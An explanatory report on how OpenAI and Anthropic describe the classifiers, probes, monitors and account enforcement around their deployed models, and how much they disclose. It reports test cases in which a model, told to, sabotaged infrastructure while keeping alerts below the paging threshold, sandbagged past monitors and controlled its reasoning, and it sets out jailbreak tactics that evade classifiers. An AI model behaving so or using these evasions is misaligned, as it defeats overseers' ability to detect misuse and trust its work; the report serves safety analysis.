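# What frontier AI developers disclose, and do not disclose, about the safeguards running around their deployed models

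## What is a production safety stack, and what would it take to know what is in it?

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People reach these models through a chat application or through an API, which lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. In both cases the developer surrounds the model with other software that screens what users type, screens what the model writes, and tracks accounts over weeks. This software is meant to keep the model from giving serious help to someone who wants, for instance, to culture a dangerous virus or break into a power company's network. A safety stack is the whole set of safeguards that act on a deployed AI system, from the model's own learned tendency to decline harmful requests to the closing of accounts. A production stack serves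 real users, unlike a prototype in a research paper.

Developers use several safeguards because no single one is reliable. Attackers write jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which had more than 100 expert contributors, cites one crowdsourcing project that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The usual response is defence in depth, which means combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does limited damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had already described developers adopting this strategy.

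To judge such a stack, an outsider needs to know which safeguards it contains, what each covers, how they connect and how much each contributes. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, sorts protective measures into five broad types. Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, for example by filtering the training data. Behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse. Detection and intervention includes the automated systems that read traffic and act on it. Access control governs who may use the model and what the model itself may access. Supporting ecosystem measures help people outside the company defend themselves, for example when a developer shares threat information with governments. A safety stack draws on the middle three types, since capability limitation is applied before deployment and ecosystem measures operate outside the product.

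*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), sorts safeguards into three categories by function. System safeguards stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards stop threat actors from gaining access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. Maintenance complicates disclosure, because a developer that keeps repairing its stack is soon running different safeguards from the ones it described at launch.

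### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a chat application for help growing a virus in a laboratory. In a full stack, the request meets seven layers. Real stacks may leave out some layers or change their order.

Account checks come first, before any software reads the request, so they rely only on what the company already knows about the customer, such as identity, location and past conduct. Their result can affect the later safeguards, because some developers run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users looser safeguards than the public gets. A verified vaccine researcher, for example, might receive an answer that an unvetted user would not. When the model acts as an agent, running code or using the web by itself, access control also restricts the model. The developer can confine it to a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) or require a person's approval before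 any code runs.

An input classifier, a separate model that labels text as harmful or harmless, then reads the prompt. Developers can instruct an ordinary language model to do this, which takes little work to set up but requires a call to that model for every message. Or they can train a dedicated model on labelled examples, which takes longer to develop but is usually cheaper and faster to run. Either way, the input classifier does not have the model's answer when it labels the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes attackers who split a harmful question into innocent-looking fragments, scattered them through a piece of computer code and told the model to put the question back together.

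If the prompt passes, it goes to the model, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests. This layer, called trained refusal, rarely lacks context because the model works from the entire conversation. However, the training doesn't remove the model's ability to carry out those requests. As the Frontier Model Forum notes, an attacker can get past trained refusal by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps, and someone who can fine-tune the model (train it further) may undo it with a few dozen harmful examples.

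Two kinds of detector can work while the model is still producing its response. An activation probe reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it uses to compute each next word. A chain-of-thought monitor reads the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Either may catch a problem that isn't visible in the finished text. But written reasoning can easily become unreliable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model that developers train to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead.

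An output classifier reads the answer, sometimes in small batches as the text streams to the user, so that the system can stop it partway through. Attackers can exploit a classifier that reads only the answer, too. In tests reported by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, attackers got the model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, which made the output look like a recipe to any classifier that had not seen the prompt. The researchers' remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against a pair of separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The second rate is less than half the first, but two cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

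The detectors described so far each work within a single conversation, so an attacker can try to evade them by breaking a task into harmless-looking questions and asking them in separate conversations. Review across conversations can catch this. Automated monitors check an account's logged history after the fact and pass hard cases to human reviewers. People judge ambiguous material better than current software does, but they are slow, and they have to read users' private conversations. An attacker who spreads the questions over several accounts may also escape this review.

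Account enforcement comes last. Staff or automated systems restrict, suspend or ban an account based on the pattern of flags it has collected, and in severe cases the company may go to the police. Because enforcement relies on these flags, the mistakes of every earlier detector carry over into it. OpenAI's system card for its GPT-5.6 models describes a broadly similar stack, from trained refusal to account bans and trusted access.

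### How an activation probe works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each of its internal layers it represents every token as a long list of numbers, the activations. Researchers who build a probe pick one layer and collect the activations for many texts that they have labelled harmful or harmless. From these they fit a second list of the same length, the weights, which say how strongly each number counts towards "harmful". In the simplest version, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use as a baseline, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products for each token, and averages over the tokens:

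score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens, x₁ to xₙ are their activations, w is the list of weights, and the dot stands for "multiply matching entries and add". The system flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. (In practice the researchers also add a constant and squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1. Both steps preserve the order of the scores, so they only change the number at which the threshold sits.)

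In a toy example, a text has two tokens with three activations each, and the detector's weights are (2, −1, 0.5). The first token, with activations (1, 0, 2), scores 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, and the second, with (0, 1, 0), scores −1. The average is 1, so a detector with a threshold of 0.8 would flag the text. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also more harmless text. Every detector in the stack has this trade-off, so a reader can infer little about how strict a detector is from its name.

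Probes need little extra computation because they only multiply and add activations that the model already computes to write its answer. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the added computation at about 0.1% of the main model's, a figure they call illustrative because the true one depends on confidential details of the architecture. For comparison, they estimate that screening traffic for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku raises running costs by roughly 25%.

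Averaging scores over a long input can hide a short harmful passage. If 50 harmful tokens score 4 each and all the others score 0, the average is 2 for a text of 100 tokens but 0.02 for a document of 10,000, which is below almost any useful threshold. Researchers therefore use the peak of a moving average or the score of the highest-scoring token instead. However, Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Because a probe fits one particular model, developers also generally have to retrain it for each new version.

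### How a cascade works

Some detectors need much more compute than others, so developers chain them in a cascade. A detector that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) are harmful. Stage one flags 5% of the traffic, or 50,000 exchanges, including 95 of the harmful ones. Stage two checks only those 50,000 and catches, on average, 90% of the 95. Overall recall, the share of harmful exchanges that the system detects, is therefore 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.

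The cascade costs much less than running stage two on every exchange. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compute its cost per exchange as the cost of stage one, plus the cost of stage two times the fraction of traffic that reaches it. If stage one costs 1 unit and stage two costs 100, the cascade in the example, which sends 5% of traffic to stage two, costs 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per exchange instead of 100.

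Stage one can tolerate many false alarms because a flag there leads to a second check, not a refusal. In the example, 49,905 of its 50,000 flags fall on harmless exchanges. If stage two wrongly flags 1% of those, the system blocks about 499 harmless exchanges along with the roughly 85 harmful ones. The final flag rate, meaning the share of all traffic that the system flags rightly or wrongly, is then about 0.06%, and only about one in seven blocked exchanges is harmful. A low flag rate is good for customers, but it isn't evidence of high recall on its own, since a detector that never flagged anything would have a flag rate of zero.

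The five harmful exchanges that stage one missed never reach stage two, so no improvement to stage two can lift overall recall above 95%. An attacker needs to fool only the weaker detector. A developer's published figures can also mislead readers. If a company reported "90% recall" for stage two, the figure would be accurate, but the whole system would catch only 85.5% of harmful exchanges.

Designs vary, so two companies could both truthfully announce "a probe and a classifier" while running quite different systems. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds: the probe decides the clear cases in both directions, and a language model decides only the uncertain cases in between. When the language model handled about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either detector alone, though the error bars were wide.

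### Where developers describe their safeguards

Information about safeguards reaches different readers through five kinds of document.

A system card, or model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, risks and safeguards. Anyone can read it, including rival companies and would-be attackers. Cards also change after release, so a claim about a safety stack needs a date. For example, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, a public index of the company's cards, lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card for an update of October 29, 2026.

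A frontier framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It is also written for the public, but it sets rules in advance and need not describe any particular stack. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model that reaches its "High" capability level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. This rule does not specify which safeguards would be sufficient for a given model.

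A safeguards report is a document that argues that a set of safeguards is good enough. UK AISI recommends that developers state what the safeguards must achieve, list the planned safeguards, gather evidence on them, plan regular reassessment, and then justify the conclusion that all this is sufficient. It also sees value in review by relevant third parties and in publication, with redactions if necessary. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives a worked example of this argument. The main readers, however, are usually inside the company. OpenAI describes the safeguards part of its GPT-5.6 card as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which went to its Safety Advisory Group. According to OpenAI's framework update, this group of internal safety leaders reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final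 decision.

Research papers, which developers write for other machine-learning researchers, tend to contain the most technical detail, including formulas, training methods and error rates. But a paper describes an experiment, which may differ from the deployed system. Kramár and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, write that their findings "informed" the deployment of probes in Gemini. This is good evidence that Gemini has probes, but weak evidence that it runs any specific probe from the paper.

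The regulator's file is the document that a developer sends to a public authority. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with EU law, developers write a Framework and a Model Report. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares the first to existing frontier frameworks and the second to model cards. The comparison fits their contents better than their readership. According to the law firm BCLP, developers must give the Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models, before they put a model on the market. The public gets a summarised version "as necessary", in the words of a legal summary on LexBlog.

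### The eight facts that make up composition

For each safeguard in a stack, a full account would state eight facts.

1. Existence: whether the safeguard runs on the deployed system at all, as opposed to a test system or a plan.
2. Type: whether it is a trained refusal, a classifier, a probe, a chain-of-thought monitor, human review or an account rule, and what it reads.
3. Domains covered: biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud or something else. A detector trained for one domain may be useless in another.
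4. Products and users covered: whether it protects the chat application, the API and every model in the family, and whether vetted users or large customers get a different version.
5. Trigger and threshold: what sets it off, and at what score.
6. Action taken: whether a flag blocks the answer, pauses it, sends it to another detector, alerts a reviewer or merely leaves a record. In a shadow deployment the developer runs a safeguard on real traffic and records its decisions without letting them take effect, so the safeguard exists and protects nobody.
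7. Measured performance: its recall and its false positive rate (the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags), together with the test set and the kind of attacker behind the figures.
8. Share of the work done: how much of the stack's protection depends on this safeguard.

The eighth fact is harder to measure than it sounds. Suppose that trained refusal stops 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and an output classifier stops 90 of the remaining 100, so ten get through. By a simple count, refusal stops ten times as many requests as the classifier. But if the classifier would catch 90% of whatever reached it, switching off either layer would let 100 requests through instead of ten, and by that measure the two contribute equally. If instead every request that gets past refusal also gets past the classifier, the classifier adds nothing, however well it scores when tested alone.

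Published tests often cover one layer at a time. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI cautions that some results are for the model alone, without the rest of the safety stack, so it expects fewer violations in actual use. The difference between the violation rates for the model alone and in actual use would be a first measure of what the other layers contribute together. To estimate each layer's contribution, an outsider would need results from the same attacks with individual layers switched off.

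## What does OpenAI disclose about the safeguards around its models?

OpenAI describes its production safeguards mainly in its system cards. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, covers a family of three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI treats all three as "High" capability in two domains: biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. The card's safeguards chapter covers these two domains and is the public summary of OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI left out details it considers unsuitable for publication, such as information that could help attackers, so it may well have figures that the card doesn't include.

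### The GPT-5.6 stack, from prompt to ban

OpenAI gives help with fixing a failing respiratory virus experiment as an example of what the stack restricts for ordinary users of Sol. This work is dual-use because a vaccine laboratory and someone building a weapon would both need such help.

The first safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. For biology, OpenAI did this training separately from that of its classifiers so that the two would be less likely to fail on the same prompts. In tests of the model alone, Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology prompts and 91.1% of dual-use ones, compared with 95.8% and 92.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. But Sol avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of harmless questions, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. Sol is therefore a little more permissive, which leaves more for the surrounding software to catch.

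While Sol writes an answer, activation classifiers (OpenAI's version of the activation probe) monitor the model's internal patterns for signs that it is about to produce harmful content. If they detect such signs, the system pauses the text streaming to the user and runs a separate check on whether the content is harmful. It then either blocks the answer or resumes the stream. OpenAI does not identify the separate check, but it may be the safety reasoner described below, since concerning conversations go there next. OpenAI reserves this process for "higher risk use cases", a phrase it doesn't define. Sol and Terra each have activation classifiers trained and tuned for that model. Luna has none, and OpenAI's only explanation is the general statement that it matches safeguards to what each model can do.

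A two-tier monitor, a cascade as defined earlier, scans the conversations of all three models. The first tier is a fast topical classifier that decides only whether the content concerns one of the two domains, so a virology student and someone planning a poisoning should both trigger it. Sol and Terra use both new topical classifiers that read activations and an updated version of the classifiers from GPT-5.5 and earlier models. Luna uses only the updated version. A flag from any one classifier sends the content to the second tier, so the first tier misses fewer harmful cases but the second has more content to check.

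The second tier is the safety reasoner, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI compares it to gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download and use to classify content under a written policy. The reasoner determines which category of OpenAI's threat taxonomy the response falls into, if any, and blocks the response if that category counts as high risk. OpenAI writes in the card's introduction that it scans "certain conversations", but in the safeguards chapter it writes that the monitor scans all of them. Both could be true if the first tier scans every conversation and the reasoner scans only what the first tier passes on.

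OpenAI uses the monitor to restrict some dual-use help that the models haven't learned to refuse, including help with large-scale automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Sol might also answer the question about the respiratory virus, so the monitor would have to stop it. Counting the layers of safeguards therefore overstates the protection against such requests, because the model hasn't learned to refuse them.

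OpenAI runs two trusted access programmes. Trusted Access for Biology Research admits organisations, and Trusted Access for Cyber also admits individuals who verify their identity. Members can get help with narrowly defined dual-use tasks, but OpenAI continues to monitor them and still blocks requests in the highest-risk categories.

For everyone else, repeated flags can lead to action against the account. An account that crosses a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI can then add monitoring, impose stricter blocking, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, cut off advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. Businesses that serve many people through the API can attach an identifier to each person's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one end user without cutting off the whole business. OpenAI does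 not publish the thresholds, and says they vary by product and will keep changing.

### What the recall figures measure

OpenAI reports recall for the two-tier monitor as a whole:

| Domain | Overall | Prompt | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

The test set is deliberately difficult. It combines borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigations team wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI had not seen in real use. Subject experts and employees checked the examples. This mixture could understate recall, which is probably higher on blatant requests than on borderline ones. It could also overstate recall, because the cases from traffic and investigations are ones OpenAI had already noticed, so harmful conversations that escape notice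 are likely to be under-represented. OpenAI does not state the size of the set, so readers can't calculate error bars.

OpenAI also does not define the columns. "Prompt" probably counts the cases caught from the user's message, "generation" those caught from the model's answer, and "overall" those caught from either. If so, the table also shows how much the two checks' misses overlap. If the misses were independent, the monitor would miss about 1.3% of the biology cases (12.3% × 10.3%), but it misses 5.2%. In cybersecurity, it would miss about 5.1% (25.1% × 20.2%), but it misses 19.4%. Checking the answer alone would miss 20.2% of the cybersecurity cases, so checking the prompt as well reduces misses by less than one percentage point. Multiplying the miss rates of the stack's parts would therefore greatly overstate its strength.

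The table gives one set of numbers for three models. Luna lacks the activation-based topical classifiers, so its recall could differ from that of Sol and Terra, and the card does not make clear which configuration the numbers describe. OpenAI gives one other recall figure, an "early" 93.5%, for key prompts from red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it). The red-teamers were attempting six tasks that stand in for biological threats more advanced than those "High" safeguards address. OpenAI shared the underlying scenarios with selected outsiders but has not published them.

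OpenAI does not disclose the monitor's false positive rate, its thresholds, separate results for each component, or the share of traffic it flags or blocks. The only component result OpenAI gives is that the reasoner performs comparably to the one for GPT-5.5. The missing false positive rate matters most for one of the card's headline claims, that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. Without that rate, outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase comes from blocking attackers and how much from blocking programmers doing legitimate work. OpenAI concedes that these safeguards can create friction for harmless users, and it lets people in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, retry a prompt on a less capable model.

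One OpenAI experiment comes close to testing the safeguards with a layer switched off. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests without being redesigned for each. It then tried the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark built from real software vulnerabilities. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, about the same as Sol without the jailbreak (83.6%). With blocking on, the attack's success rate was 10.0%, and it fell to 0% after further fixes. Nearly all the protection on these tasks came from the blocking layers, since trained refusal stopped almost nothing.

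The 0% result may not hold for other attacks or domains. OpenAI tested one attack in one domain, and its engineers had already studied and patched that attack. UK AISI, which tested the same stack, found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. OpenAI also tested the blocking layers only as a unit, so the experiment can't show whether the activation classifiers catch anything the older monitor would have missed.

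### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

The two-tier monitor is the oldest of the automated systems outside the model. Its topical classifiers go back to GPT-5.5 and earlier releases. OpenAI added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. For the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, the main investment went into the model itself, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post published two days before the September 3 launch. Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates "Critical" in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

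In the cyber jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for Sol. The share of attacks that succeeded therefore fell by a factor of almost five. These figures measure trained refusal, because the tests send attacks directly to the main model, without the classifiers that surround it in production. OpenAI also presents the figures as a result of its work on the model layer.

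Part of the gap comes from how OpenAI made the test. OpenAI expected Sol to do badly on the card's fixed jailbreak sets because the attacker models that wrote the prompts were told to defeat earlier GPT models. The 91.5% probably comes from these sets, and if so, it compares a new model with an old one on attacks aimed at the old one. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data, to guard against Astra simply memorising the attacks. Astra also did better against attackers that adapt over several turns, and OpenAI had kept those attackers out of training too. The improvement is therefore probably real, but probably smaller against attackers who design their prompts for Astra.

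The biology results changed in the same direction. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe prompts and 97.0% of dual-use prompts, both well above Sol's scores. It avoided needless refusals on 97.8% of harmless prompts, slightly below Sol's score.

OpenAI also trained a second, stricter refusal boundary into Astra, which it turns on for accounts it assesses as higher risk. Under this boundary, Astra declines most of the dual-use cyber work it would normally do. The monitors also process more context for these accounts, which should help against attackers who spread a task over several conversations. OpenAI does not disclose how it identifies higher-risk accounts or how many there are.

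Daybreak Blue, at the other end, is a level of access for vetted cyber defenders. One of OpenAI's tests asks for proof-of-concept exploits, code that shows a flaw is dangerous by exploiting it. Astra completes 2.4% of these tasks without Daybreak Blue and 92% with it. For simulated attacks on an organisation's own systems, the figures are 7.4% and 76.9%. On a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, even Daybreak Blue users get full answers to only 3.5%. These figures give a better idea than anything in the GPT-5.6 card of how much the public stack withholds, including from people with good reasons to ask, but they don't show whether the model or the monitor withholds it.

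OpenAI's description of the misuse monitor, by contrast, hardly changed between the two cards. The Astra card repeats the statement that the reasoner performs comparably to GPT-5.5's, so readers can't tell how the reasoner compares with the version that ran two months earlier.

### A monitor for the model's own actions

The safeguards described so far mostly protect against harmful users. When OpenAI launched Astra, it added a monitor for misalignment, here meaning actions by the model outside what the user intended. OpenAI's examples are moving sensitive data without authorisation and making destructive changes that nobody requested. The monitor reads Astra's chain of thought, its actions, and the conversation's inputs and outputs. *Path to Astra* describes it as a system of classifiers modelled on the one that monitors OpenAI's internal use of its models.

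OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the launch, states that the monitor covers all tool-using inference in Astra's external deployment, at significant compute cost. The card is more specific, and what happens after a detection depends on how the customer reaches the model:

- In ChatGPT and Codex, the monitor can pause a task. The user may then be able to read an explanation, review what the agent did and decide whether to resume.
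- In the Responses API, the monitor can stop a conversation, and the customer cannot resume it.
- Some Responses API requests keep no persistent record that links one request to the next. The monitor can still send the customer an alert about these, but it cannot assemble them into a full sequence of actions or pause the conversation automatically.
- In the Chat Completions API the monitor does not run, because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there.

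No other safeguard in the two cards has such a precise statement of coverage. A company that builds on Astra can work out whether its product gets intervention, alerts or nothing. OpenAI also discloses that the monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes. The monitor can also miss misbehaviour, although OpenAI has set its thresholds "to be conservative".

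OpenAI gives no recall or false positive rate for the external monitor, but the Astra card reports extensive tests of related monitors, including parts of the internal system. In one test, researchers told Astra to secretly sabotage a replica of OpenAI's infrastructure while working on an ordinary coding task. A specialised monitor that could read both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught nearly every attempt. The internal production system was less reliable at alerting the security team, which it pages only for problems it gives the top urgency rank. Astra sometimes kept its sabotage below that rank.

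Researchers also tested for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. When they told Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, the first layer of the production monitor caught almost none of it. On coding tasks the same layer caught less than half, and only 2.1% when Astra was also told to avoid detection. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model is hiding its ability or doesn't have it. Breaking into a server leaves more evidence. In a test where Astra attacked a planted target, a monitor with full context caught every successful attack. These results are fairly reassuring for customers worried about deleted files or stolen data, but much less so for evaluators who need to know that a model is trying its best.

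This monitoring relies on the model's chain of thought, which Astra can control more easily than earlier models could. Researchers asked models to reason under odd constraints, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. In reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Astra also tends to reason more briefly, which leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI stresses that its findings on evading monitors come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to do so. It calls the model's alignment the primary defence and monitoring an additional layer.

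OpenAI discloses a flag rate in one place, for a simulation in which it replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and had its monitor grade the results. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, where 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, the monitor flagged 34 tasks (0.063%) at 3 or higher and 13.62% at 1 or 2. The corresponding figures for Sol were 0.135% and 19.46%. OpenAI does not report how many of the flags were correct, so Astra's lower rates could reflect better behaviour, reasoning that reveals less, or both.

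### What OpenAI updates after launch

OpenAI revises its cards after publication, but the recorded revisions are mostly about evaluations. The Astra card's change log has six entries for September 2026. On September 9, OpenAI clarified its alignment tests and rewrote a section on models that reason about how they will be graded. On September 22, it corrected health scores from a misconfigured test, pointed readers to updated alignment evaluations, and added an appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On September 29, it added an appendix on dots, a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. None of the entries records a change to the classifiers, monitors or thresholds around Astra itself.

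The body of the GPT-5.6 card contains two similar dated notes. One, from June 27, mentions corrected plots. It predates the card's publication, so it presumably comes from an earlier version. The other, from August 3, adds tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads.

OpenAI's safeguards and enforcement thresholds change over time. OpenAI writes that it reproduces, fixes and retests jailbreaks as people report them, and its September post mentions a rapid-response programme that runs 24 hours a day. Without a log of these changes, readers can't tell how accurate the July recall table still is.

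OpenAI publishes separate documents for larger changes. By late November 2026, its index of cards listed a system card for GPT-6 Cyber, an addendum to the Astra card for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, an October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and the later Luna addendum mentioned earlier. It also listed a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images, the only entry devoted to a detector. Publishing separate documents preserves the history, since OpenAI does not overwrite the July description with the September one, but readers have to consult several documents to learn which safeguards surround a particular model.

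### Scoring the disclosures

The table below shows how fully OpenAI discloses the eight facts from the previous section for each of five safeguards. It draws on both cards and uses the GPT-5.6 figures for the misuse monitor. "Partly" means OpenAI describes the fact but leaves out something a reader would need to use the description.

| Fact | Trained refusal | Activation classifiers | Two-tier misuse monitor | Misalignment monitor | Account enforcement |
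|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Type | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Domains covered | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Products and users covered | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Trigger and threshold | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Action taken | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measured performance | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
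| Share of the work done | No | No | No | No | No |

By this count, OpenAI discloses 21 of the 40 facts, partly discloses 12 and withholds 7. The total slightly overstates how open the company is, because the table gives equal weight to whether a safeguard exists and how well it works, and its existence is much easier to disclose.

Some of the scores are judgement calls. Every safeguard gets "partly" for its trigger because OpenAI describes the kind of content or behaviour that sets it off but not the score at which it fires. The misuse monitor gets "partly" for coverage because OpenAI does not spell out which of its blocks trusted access removes. Trained refusal gets a "yes" for performance because the biology results include both harmful and harmless prompts, so they show how much harmless use it blocks as well as how much harmful use it catches. The CyberGym experiment isn't enough to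 change the bottom row because it compares refusal with all the blocking layers combined and uses a single attack.

Account enforcement has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI lists the penalties in detail but does not report how many accounts it has restricted or banned for biological or cyber misuse, how quickly it acted, or how often it punished the wrong person.

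## What does Anthropic disclose about the safeguards around its models?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its safeguards across a wider range of documents than OpenAI does: research papers, a safeguards report, system cards and periodic Risk Reports. These documents cover different models at different dates, so a figure from one may not apply to a system described in another.

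### The first classifiers and the ASL-3 report

Anthropic's current stack grew out of *Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2025 paper by Sharma and colleagues. A constitution here is a written list of the kinds of content a classifier should allow or block. The researchers used a language model to turn the list into training examples, then trained one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Together, the classifiers increased refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In a later paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues concede that the added refusals and computation limited the system's use in deployment.

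Anthropic first deployed models with such classifiers in May 2025, under the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard of its frontier framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The standard requires safeguards that make a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", according to Anthropic's report on activating it. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report lists classifiers that block harmful uses in real time and more powerful offline classifiers that look for jailbreaks. Anthropic also discloses there that some users can access models without the real-time blocks.

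Anthropic disclosed the limits of these measures. They cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so the ASL-3 classifiers of 2025 were not intended to protect against cyberattacks or fraud. The measures target universal jailbreaks, so an attack that works on a single question is out of scope. Isolated facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin, are also out of scope.

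### How Constitutional Classifiers++ works

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the January 2026 paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, compares four systems, all trained to block help with CBRN weapons. Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight test questions. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them, each in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

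| System | Relative compute cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt, first checks the prompt alone. It uses 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers because a larger model has to read the output. In the two-stage cascade, a model about a third the size of the main classifier screens all traffic and passes roughly 10% of it to the main classifier. The final system replaces the screening model with a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of the guarded model.

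Training a probe to work while an answer is still streaming raises a difficulty. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge the exchange token by token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% verdict on the shared paragraph, because the label is "harmful" in one case and "harmless" in the other. The researchers therefore weight each token's error by the score the probe gives it:

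weight of token t = exp(zₜ) / (the sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

Here z is the probe's score, and a higher score means the text is more likely to be harmful. A token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty and raise its score only when the harmful part begins. The weighting also heavily penalizes confident false alarms, which suits a system where a single flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

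The second change is smoothing. During training, the researchers average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so one odd word can't trigger a flag. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so it needs to store only one number between tokens.

When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines both scores:

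final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

With invented scores of 2 from the probe and −1 from the classifier, the final score is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would block this exchange, although the classifier alone would have let it through. Combining the two helps because their results overlap less than those of two classifiers that both read text. On a fixed set of about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the probe and the Haiku classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone.

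The researchers ran the final system in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges was flagged. The researchers contrast this 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. The reduction is smaller when measured against their own version of the older pair, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The two-stage cascade refused 0.036%, less than the final system flagged.

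The saving in compute is much clearer. The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the two-stage cascade. If the older pair still added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the new system would add less than 1%.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. The researchers rank this system as the most robust of the four, but one vulnerability is too little evidence for that ranking. At the two-stage cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would yield between one and two vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is to be expected if the two systems are equally strong.

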